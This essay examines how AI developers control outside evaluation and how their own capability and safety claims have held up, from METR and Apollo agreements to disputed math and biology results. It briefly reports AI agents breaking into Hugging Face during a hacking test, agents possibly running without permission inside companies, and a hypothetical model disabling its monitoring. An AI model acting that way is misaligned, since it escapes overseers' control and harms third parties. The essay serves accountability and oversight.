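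A company can enforce its terms without blocking evaluation. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's engineers had used its coding tools in breach of its terms. It said OpenAI could still have access for benchmarking and safety tests. Writing the same exception into the terms for everyone would protect academics too.

The database industry shows how much contract terms can limit published research. In the early 1980s David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and his colleagues published a benchmark of database systems on which Oracle's product did badly. By DeWitt's account, Oracle's head, Larry Ellison, asked DeWitt's department to fire him. Oracle then barred its customers from publishing benchmark results without its permission, and other vendors copied the rule, now known as a *DeWitt clause*. Researchers kept testing the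 products, but they often replaced the names of commercial systems with labels such as "DBMS-X", so readers couldn't tell which ones had been slow.

Database vendors reasonably argued that a careless tester can make a good product look bad, because an expert can tune a database to run many times faster than it does with its default settings. AI developers make the same argument about elicitation. But a vendor can also use the clause to block careful tests, and it has little reason to block a careless test that flatters its product. Amazon Web Services has used a better rule, which discourages bad testing without giving Amazon a veto. It lets customers publish benchmarks of its services if they include everything needed to repeat the tests and let Amazon publish tests of their products in return.

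An AI developer can get much of the effect of a DeWitt clause by closing the account a researcher needs for the next test. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed limiting that power. Under a legal safe harbor, developers would promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow rules for disclosing the flaws they find. Under a technical safe harbor, they would also promise not to suspend those researchers' accounts. Because anyone can claim to be a researcher, the paper proposed letting universities or other independent bodies approve applicants, or giving people who lose access an independent appeal.

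Researchers have had little help from the law since. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety research from the ban on breaking digital locks. It reasoned that the researchers' problems came from the companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption wouldn't change.

AI Evaluator Forum's public letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) revived part of the idea. It asks developers to protect outside evaluators who work inside their companies from retaliation, including lawsuits, over unflattering conclusions. It also asks for funding arrangements that would continue despite such conclusions. It calls for broader access for other independent researchers but sets no conditions, so an academic with an ordinary account would still depend on the terms of use.

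### What outside evaluators may publish

Evaluators with special access sign stricter agreements. METR, a nonprofit that tests whether frontier models could act dangerously on their own, has worked with most of the leading US developers. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports since 2023, twelve of them produced in partnership with developers. The other three had no company involvement and covered open-weight Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen. METR takes no payment for this work but accepts access and free use of the models.

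METR described who controlled the text of two other reports it published in 2026. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risk that AI agents inside four companies might start running without permission. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR investigated the incident with Redwood Research, another safety organisation. Apollo Research, which tests models for covert disobedience, announced its own terms with OpenAI in November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes those terms.

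| Agreement | What the developer could do to the report | What the evaluator could tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, early 2026 | Redact or anonymise its own non-public information, or withdraw silently before approving any of it for release | Whatever redactions METR judged highly relevant to its conclusions |
| METR and Redwood with OpenAI, summer 2026 | Redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work | Whether OpenAI had removed anything important |
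| Apollo with OpenAI, from November 2026 | Request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How the redactions affect its conclusions |

None of these agreements gave a developer the right to approve the whole report. That is progress, because METR previously had to submit some reports to companies for approval.

The companies still had influence over the first report. METR admits that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant", and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. A good editor would cut weak and irrelevant claims anyway, but METR also says that its need for good relationships with companies affected these decisions, and readers can't check them. A worse flaw is that a company expecting a bad result could have withdrawn without readers learning that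 it had ever taken part.

In the Hugging Face investigation, METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. Readers saw less of the evidence, but they could still see what the investigators had concluded from it.

The other edits are harder to judge. After feedback from OpenAI, METR and Redwood made corrections and also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Some of this was probably ordinary editing, but a change in emphasis can bury a finding, for example by moving it from the summary to an appendix. The investigators say they knew that a harsh experience might deter other developers from inviting outsiders in after an incident, and that this influenced their drafting, but they stand by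 their conclusions. They could let readers check how the edits changed the report by publishing the draft that OpenAI saw, with the secrets blacked out, beside the final version.

OpenAI also controlled the evidence. It set the dates that the investigation covered, and its own handling of the incident was outside the agreed scope. The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. OpenAI gave them a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. It deserves credit for filling the gaps, but the investigators couldn't have forced it to.

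Confidentiality can also prevent an evaluator from correcting a false claim. METR (2026) tells its staff not to comment on labs using non-public information. They may repeat a published comparison between two models, but outside official communications they should avoid blanket remarks, such as that no lab is close to being able to do a certain task. Suppose a newspaper reports that AI can't do a certain task, and a METR researcher has just watched an unreleased model do it. The researcher is one of the few independent people who know the report is wrong, and has to keep quiet. The same applies if a developer exaggerates what an unreleased model can do. The rule is reasonable, since developers wouldn't share unreleased models with people who talk about them, but it often leaves the developer as the only party free to correct the record. (A contract can even hide the relationship itself, as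 FrontierMath's non-disclosure terms did at first.)

### The September 2026 pledges

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a developer with much the same access as its employees. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence".

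Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported the following month that, as late as 5 October, both companies had been seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The report relied on two unnamed people, one of whom said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October. The companies feared that embedded evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. They were considering having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators at one lab from working at another at the same time.

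Both companies disputed parts of this. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text. Anthropic said evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and what they published. But it confirmed it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models work.

That exception is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise. A new evaluator may well misread the data, but Anthropic could respond by commenting on the draft or publishing a reply. A right of approval would also let Anthropic block a correct report, and it applies to the evaluators least able to object. Anthropic has since given a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) promises that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments.

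OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo and two other organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match. OpenAI promised access to only some of the internal resources its researchers use, depending on the assessment. METR, for instance, will set its own priorities, but only within one large training run.

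Apollo also accepted an unusual rule that it can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule keeps rumours and misunderstandings out of the report, but it also lets OpenAI hold back a true statement by one of its engineers. As a protection, Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI has declined to attest and how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

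### How to tell a secret from a conclusion

The evaluators' public letter offers a starting point. AI Evaluator Forum would allow redactions only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety, and only through a time-limited process. A lab could not redact a finding because it was embarrassing or because a launch was near.

Intellectual property is the weak point. A person who knew of past dealings with the labs told Reuters that what the companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. Suppose an evaluator writes that a model trained with a new method tried to disable its monitoring in 3 of 20 runs. The method may be a real trade secret, and the evaluator can leave it out without weakening the finding, which is the 3 in 20 figure. A developer could still call that figure confidential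 because it came from a confidential model.

A developer can't plausibly call a failure rate a trade secret if its own system card reports success rates from similar tests. An outsider could also check whether the developer removed unflattering figures from a report but kept flattering ones of the same kind. This requires seeing the unredacted text, so the agreement should name a neutral person who may read it and state publicly whether the redactions followed the agreed grounds. A list giving the reason and expiry date for each redaction would also help readers, even if it didn't reveal what was removed.

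A conclusion is also harder to remove unnoticed when readers know what question the evaluator set out to answer. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes designing assessments to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. One of the four claims Apollo will assess at OpenAI is that training did not encourage models to work covertly against their developers. Readers would notice if the final report left out that claim. This doesn't help with dangers that nobody thought to make a claim about, so evaluators also need to be free to report what they find by accident.

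### Google's review of a critical paper

A developer has the most control over researchers it employs. In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with Emily Bender of the University of Washington and others. The paper surveyed the risks of large language models, including their energy use, the biases in their training data, and their ability to produce fluent text without understanding. Google was building such models and using them in its search engine.

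Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She asked who had reviewed the paper and what exactly they objected to, and said that if Google didn't tell her, she would arrange a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru said Google had fired her.

Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI division, said that internal reviewers needed two weeks but received the paper only a day before the deadline. He also said it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Those criticisms may have been fair, but they didn't concern anything Google needed to keep secret. A conference's referees could have made them too, and the authors could have answered.

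Other employees' experience made the explanation less convincing. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive disclosures and never for the quality of the literature review. If that was the usual practice, Google applied a different standard to a paper that criticised a technology it sold. Staff also described a separate review for sensitive topics, in which a manager had told researchers to strike a positive tone in another paper, which would not protect a trade secret.

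Google did have an interest in what appeared under its name, since readers may take an employee's paper as the company's view, but a disclaimer would have dealt with that. Google's intervention failed to suppress the paper, which appeared in March 2021 and became one of the best-known criticisms of language models. The intervention may have had more effect by discouraging other employees from writing papers, though nobody can count the papers they decided not to write.

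### The dismissals at OpenAI

The more recent dispute at OpenAI concerned conversations with outside safety organisations, which rely on them to learn what is worth investigating. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information outside company procedures, as Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports. They were the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. People familiar with the matter said the three had allegedly shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation.

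Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and had given him no details of what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

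Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to mean leaking intellectual property. He denied it. The researchers' joint letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Wang wrote that OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email, KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for work and couldn't get the IT department to revoke that access afterwards. The letter added that she had notified an executive after opening a sensitive email by accident.

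OpenAI gave a fuller statement on 9 October, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said its investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", and that the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns. It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It didn't say publicly what they had shared or taken, saying it generally keeps employment matters private. METR declined to comment.

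Parts of both accounts could be true, since a researcher's job can include talking to METR without permitting them to share every document. But OpenAI could check the researchers' claim, reported in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, that they coordinated with board members and senior executives on their outside communications. Emails confirming that executives approved the contacts at issue would undermine OpenAI's explanation, while the researchers' account would suffer if the emails showed approval for some contacts and a secret document sent through another channel.

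Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, largely because of OpenAI's record. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee, says that OpenAI had dismissed him on a pretext after he took security concerns to its board. That history justifies asking for more evidence, but it doesn't show what the three researchers did. Mowshowitz accepts that OpenAI may have legal and ethical reasons for not publishing the details.

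The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but in November it signed a new agreement with METR. This makes it less likely that OpenAI wanted to end outside scrutiny. It is weaker evidence of whether OpenAI wanted tighter control over which employees talk to the people scrutinising it.

An independent investigator could settle most of this without publishing any secrets. The file should show the written policy at the time, what each person disclosed, who had approved it, and how OpenAI treated other employees who did the same thing. If a colleague shared similar material to defend the company and kept their job, that would be strong evidence that OpenAI was punishing people for their message. If OpenAI had dismissed people for similar breaches unrelated to safety, its account would be much more credible.

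Even if OpenAI was right, employees who don't know which rule the three broke may avoid talking candidly to the evaluators it has invited. The three asked OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations. OpenAI could publish those rules without disclosing anything about their cases.

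## How the labs' own claims have held up

A company that corrects other people's research should expect readers to ask how accurate its own announcements are. Outsiders have challenged several since late 2024. They found real scores that came from set-ups no customer can use, correct model answers that weren't new, figures that were changed after publication, and conclusions about safety that the company's tests didn't support.

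### Scores that outsiders could not match

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3, a model it had not yet released, had solved 25.2% of the problems on FrontierMath. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. Four months later, Epoch AI tested the released o3 and found that it solved about 10%, as Crouse reported in *OpenAI's o3* (2025).

Both numbers can be right, because OpenAI had tested a prerelease version and Epoch had since changed the number of problems. On ARC Prize's puzzles, the released o3 also did much worse than the December preview, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. OpenAI's announcement had also shown two scores for o3, one at or below 10% and one above 25%. The higher score may have required far more computing power, a special harness or a vote among many attempts.

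OpenAI's score therefore wasn't false, but it was a poor guide to the product. The released model solved a tenth of such problems, rather than the quarter that the score had led people to expect. Outsiders couldn't test the model until its release, so they couldn't have discovered the gap much sooner. OpenAI could have prevented most of the confusion by repeating the test on the released model, at the settings it sold, and publishing that score beside the first.

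It is worse for a developer to let people believe that the model it tested is the one it released. In 2025, Meta faced reports that it had published scores from an internal version of Llama 4 while releasing a different one. Meta denied boosting the scores, but its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later admitted that the company had "fudged" them, as Forlini reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026).

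The dispute over OpenAI's o1 model was about the harness, the software that runs the model on a test. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 48.9% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, while the AI researcher Alejandro Cuadron got 30%. The Decoder's *New o1 benchmark raises more questions about AI benchmarking in general* explains that OpenAI used Agentless, which leads the model through fixed steps, and Cuadron used OpenHands, which lets the model decide how to proceed. Cuadron's score therefore measures how well o1 fixes bugs when it also has to plan the work, which OpenAI's score does not.

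A gap of 19 points is large but believable. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* found that changing the harness alone changed scores on this benchmark by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, with larger effects on weaker models.

Cuadron's better point was about what OpenAI inferred from o1's results. He asked why a model that OpenAI promoted as able to reason struggled with open-ended planning. He also suspected that Agentless rewards models for remembering old fixes. That suspicion needs separate evidence, since fixed steps might help just by keeping a model on task. His own harness may not have been neutral either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest in his test, at 53%, and The Decoder notes that this model may have helped develop the procedure.

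On simpler tests, developers' numbers have held up well. Epoch AI tested one leading model from each of eight developers on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question version of the science benchmark described earlier, and found no significant difference between its own results and the published score for any of them. The scores probably agree partly because a multiple-choice test has few settings to vary.

The comparison could still have missed small exaggerations, because Epoch's results had standard errors of 2 to 3 points. Developers reported seven of the eight published scores themselves, and the other came from a third party. Six of the seven were higher than Epoch's, and the average difference across the seven was about one point. The comparison also covered only one model per developer. Elsewhere, Epoch records a bigger gap for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 65% on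 the same test according to Anthropic and 55% in Epoch's 16 runs. Epoch attributes this gap to different settings, which testers often don't report.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath raised further doubts about the o3 score. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see the questions and answers for all but 50, for which it would get only the questions. Epoch needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly. Epoch asked before introducing the benchmark in November 2024 but received permission only shortly before the o3 launch.

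Epoch then thanked OpenAI in a footnote to its paper but didn't mention that OpenAI could see most of the answers. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* that many of the more than 60 mathematicians who had written the problems still didn't know who the sponsor was. Meyer (2025) writes in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* that the story came out when an Epoch contractor complained on the forum LessWrong. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised within about a month of the launch.

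Epoch deserves some of the blame because, by its own account, the contract allowed it to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring the work. But OpenAI restricted public disclosure, which made the benchmark look independent in the weeks before OpenAI set a record on it.

Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, asked whether OpenAI had trained o3 on the problems. Epoch had only OpenAI's verbal promise not to do so. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the score was accurate but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the held-back problems. The released version's later score of 10% is weak evidence in OpenAI's favour, because if o3 had memorised the answers, that version should have kept much of its advantage, unless OpenAI had trained it differently.

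The lasting correction was to the disclosure of OpenAI's involvement. Epoch AI's current page for the benchmark, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, says that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

### Ten Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom keeps an online database of 1,103 problems that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left unsolved. In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke reported that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten that were "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. GPT-5 had found the solutions by searching existing literature, but Weil's wording implied that it had solved the problems itself.

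Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", as Nusca reported in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025). On Bloom's site, "open" means he personally doesn't know of a paper with a solution, and GPT-5 had found such papers.

The objections came within hours, according to Marcus. Sherwood News' *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend, only to be smacked down* reports that Weil deleted his post and said he had misunderstood Sellke's. The OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck, who had made a similar claim, backed down the next day. His mistake is harder to excuse because, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, he knew what GPT-5 had contributed and still used the ambiguous phrase "found solutions".

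OpenAI could have described the result accurately and still had an achievement to report. Bloom himself thought GPT-5's ability to search the literature was impressive, and the mathematician Terence Tao considers such searches the most immediate use of AI in his field.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, one of which is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved that such a flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof for 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

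OpenAI presented its Navier-Stokes result on a call with reporters before outsiders could read the proof. Stan objected to this in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* (2026). OpenAI then published a 166-page manuscript and the Lean code. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the code compiled, and Brown University mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano said his colleagues seemed to agree on that basis that the proof is correct.

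Successful compilation shows that the conclusion follows from the definitions in the code, which is much stronger evidence than a company's word. People still have to confirm that those definitions express the prize problem. Soon after the announcement, International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reported that the Clay institute had not accepted the result. OpenAI says it won't claim the prize.

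Two weeks after the announcement, mathematicians were still struggling to learn anything from the proof. Gómez-Serrano told NPR that it doesn't show which parts are important and which are routine. OpenAI's claim to have solved the problem is probably true, but the proof will help researchers, as OpenAI hopes, only if someone rewrites the paper.

The most bitter argument was over credit. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related problems. Willison recounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that they used Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, put all their drafts into Codex, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI says that on 1 September it heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems, and that it then set its model to work on all the open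 ones.

Buckmaster believes that OpenAI knew more about the pair's approach than it admitted. He asked whether it had trained the model on their Codex sessions and says he got no answer. OpenAI later said that it hadn't accessed the pair's data in its search for the proof. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, the company also said that de-identified data from their use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it couldn't rule this out. Sam Altman wrote that the two approaches appeared to be different.

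The pair had solved a different problem about the forced Euler equations, which describe an idealised fluid without friction. OpenAI acknowledges that they solved it first. OpenAI has a strong claim to the Navier–Stokes proof, since nobody else had announced one. But the rumour itself was valuable to OpenAI, because it indicated that a problem worth millions of dollars of computing was probably within reach.

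Only OpenAI can find out whether the pair's ideas reached the model through its training. It could search the training data for passages from their drafts and let a neutral mathematician inspect the results and the prompts OpenAI gave the agents.

Buckmaster also alleges that OpenAI offered him authorship if he dropped Alpöge, and that when he threatened to go public, Bubeck asked, "Why would you ruin your career?" This is one man's account of private conversations, and Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (2026) that OpenAI denied all allegations about the proof's origins. If Bubeck did say it, he was trying to keep a critic quiet by means other than argument, which would be closer to policing than anything OpenAI did in the ChatGPT Health dispute.

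### The 722 manuscripts

In September OpenAI also said that its model had resolved more than 100 open problems, but didn't say which. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and chosen the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

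OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements and citations. News reports disagree about who found the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI credited an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. If OpenAI's version is right, this is a rare case of a developer catching its own mistake, though it would have been better to run the audit before publishing.

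Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total. The share with problems could be higher, because nobody has read all the others closely. In late November, Infobae reported that about 42% of the main results had Lean versions. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable and some to contain serious errors. He is most concerned about the majority that no computer has checked.

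Human readers will find OpenAI's latest mathematical results hard to check. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He said he would have thrown it in the bin if he had received it as a journal editor. An independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the results.

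OpenAI was more careful here than it had been with the Erdős problems. It described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that the unformalised ones might contain errors, but the warning doesn't reduce the work it has left for other people. A group called the Association for Human Mathematics saw the release of so many files at once as a show of power and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

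Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. Dividing 372 groups of results by 4,000 problems suggests a success rate of about 9%, but some groups may answer several problems, and OpenAI left out correct results that it thought minor. Mathematicians can check individual proofs, but they need the failures and the prompts to judge how reliable the model is.

### Anthropic's enzymes

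Anthropic faced a similar dispute in the same month. Its biology lab had asked Claude to search a DNA database for interesting examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Scripps News reports that about 950 agents searched for 21 hours, collected 3,500 of these enzymes and picked the 20 most promising. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an unusual enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic announced that its AI had taken "the first steps of a biological discovery on its own".

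Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same system for four years. He had found the enzymes in 2022, and a 2023 patent filing that covers them lists him as a co-inventor. He had also shared with Claude drafts of his dissertation and an unpublished paper. Reporters reviewed messages and figures that documented his work, and another scientist said many people in the field knew about these systems, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*.

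Anthropic replied that it knew of no published description of the system, that it hadn't trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its biology team had no access to them. The first claim is compatible with Mestre's account, since his group hadn't published. Anthropic may well have been the first to describe the system publicly, but if Mestre's documents are genuine, Claude was not the first to find it. Anthropic says Claude's main contribution was linking the enzyme to a set of RNA molecules and a protein, but Mestre says his group made that link more than a year earlier.

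The phrase "on its own" is harder to judge. Mestre says he can't show that Anthropic took his work. He finds it more plausible that its scientists brought more prior knowledge and direction to the search than their description suggests. They gave the agents five example enzymes, but their report doesn't include the exact prompts. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

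Anthropic could answer most of this by publishing the prompts and the agents' logs. Its denial about training is clearer than OpenAI's statement on Navier–Stokes. An auditor with access to the training data could test that denial by searching for distinctive passages from Mestre's drafts.

Dario Amodei also somewhat overstated what the enzymes might do when he wrote that they "could represent a new gene editing mechanism". Shares in gene-editing companies fell after the announcement. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results interesting but preliminary, and said they don't demonstrate gene editing. Amodei did say "could", but Anthropic hadn't yet worked out what the viral sequences do.

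### Figures that changed on launch day

OpenAI published its announcement of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, took it down, and put it back the same afternoon. Some of the test scores changed between versions, and Forlini traced the changes for *Fortune* using copies saved by the Internet Archive.

| Test | Model | First version | Later on 3 September | 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
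| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| ExploitBench (hacking) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact model version, the harness and the run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the performance available to users. It also said it took the post down for a reason unrelated to the scores, which it wouldn't disclose.

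Chance could explain much of the change in the maths scores. Epoch keeps 41 of the Tier 4 problems private, and the percentages for Claude Fable 5.1 match 36, 32 and 34 correct answers out of 41. A drop of nearly ten points therefore means four fewer correct answers, a difference that could easily arise between two runs.

It is harder to tell whether chance explains the hallucination rates, because OpenAI's system card omits the number of questions in the test. With 100 questions, a rate of 4.2% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so chance could explain the difference between Astra's two rates, but it almost certainly couldn't with several thousand questions. The rates for both OpenAI models also fell together and then returned to exactly their old values, which looks more like a change in the test's set-up or scoring than random variation.

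Some of the edits helped Anthropic. On HealthBench Professional, a medical test, Claude Fable 5.1's listed score rose from 56.6% to 58.1% and Claude Opus 5's from 54.5% to 56.4%. Astra's FrontierMath score never changed. These facts, together with the reversals, make a rushed launch a more likely explanation than a plan to mislead. Still, when the post became widely readable, it listed Astra's hallucination rate at half the original value and the rival model's maths score at its lowest.

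Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch. He wants companies that revise a score to report what changed in the assessment. Readers would have learned more from a short, dated list of corrections under OpenAI's post, like the one Epoch keeps for FrontierMath, than they did from the company's general explanation.

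### From test scores to claims of safety

In 2025 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published safety reports that included tests of whether their models could help people make biological weapons or break into computer systems. The companies concluded that most of the models fell short of a dangerous level, but they usually didn't explain how the results supported that conclusion or what results would have changed it.

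OpenAI's report on o3 gave results from four tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. The model scored near the top of the scale on one and matched or beat human experts on the others. OpenAI said its models couldn't yet help novices make known biological threats, but were close to being able to. It didn't explain why such high scores weren't enough to show that they already could.

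Google DeepMind gave six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro without any human scores for comparison. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had done better than an earlier model at attacking three simulated networks, but did not say how much better. The earlier model had already succeeded on two of the three.

These gaps don't prove that the conclusions were wrong, since the companies may have had good reasons that they didn't publish. But outsiders couldn't check the reasoning, and a company that doesn't name its threshold in advance can always decide afterwards that its model is below it.

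Weak elicitation makes the problem worse because it produces low scores, which look reassuring in these tests. On part of RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for a version of Claude Sonnet. METR had obtained 0.51 with the same version, though Anthropic cautioned that the two figures weren't directly comparable. Google DeepMind's score on a similar test rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when it gave the model credit for several attempts instead of one.

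In the most extreme case, outside researchers repeated one set of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, and the score rose from 5% to 100%. Meta's conclusion that its model wasn't dangerous turned out to be right, but the evidence for it was bad. These cases aren't a random sample, so they can't show how far a typical safety report understates a model's capabilities, but they do show that the error can be very large.

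Developers know how to elicit strong performance when they want to advertise it. OpenAI says the scores in its post on Astra are the maximum at any effort setting. In its 2025 safety tests, however, it gave the model a single attempt at AI research tasks, as Anthropic did. A developer should work at least as hard to elicit dangerous abilities as it does the ones it sells.

OpenAI was considering restoring GPT-5.6 Sol's ExploitBench score to 5.5% because customers can't buy the reasoning level that produced 11.5%. Customers should look at the lower score, but someone judging how well the model can hack needs the higher one, since OpenAI's staff and anyone who stole the model could use that reasoning level. OpenAI could publish both scores and state the reasoning level beside each.

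Reporting on evaluations still lacked detail in autumn 2026. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the GPT-6 Astra system card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations, and that it gives "barely any details" about the hallucination test. But that test measures accuracy, so their example doesn't show whether OpenAI now justifies its conclusions about dangerous abilities better than it did for o3. Apollo's planned assessments of OpenAI's safety claims should provide better evidence.

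### Who found the errors

Outsiders found most of these problems, though few had the job of checking AI companies. Bloom maintained a database, Mestre had studied the enzymes for years, and a contractor thought the FrontierMath mathematicians deserved to know who was paying. Rivals commented quickly but were less useful. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the Erdős post "embarrassing", while Bloom explained what was wrong with it.

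How long it took to check each claim depended mostly on who held the evidence. The Erdős claim was refuted within hours because Bloom's database was public, and *Fortune* needed about a day to compare saved copies of a web page. The o3 gap took four months to appear because outsiders couldn't test the model until its release. The credit disputes remain unresolved because the companies hold the training data and prompts.

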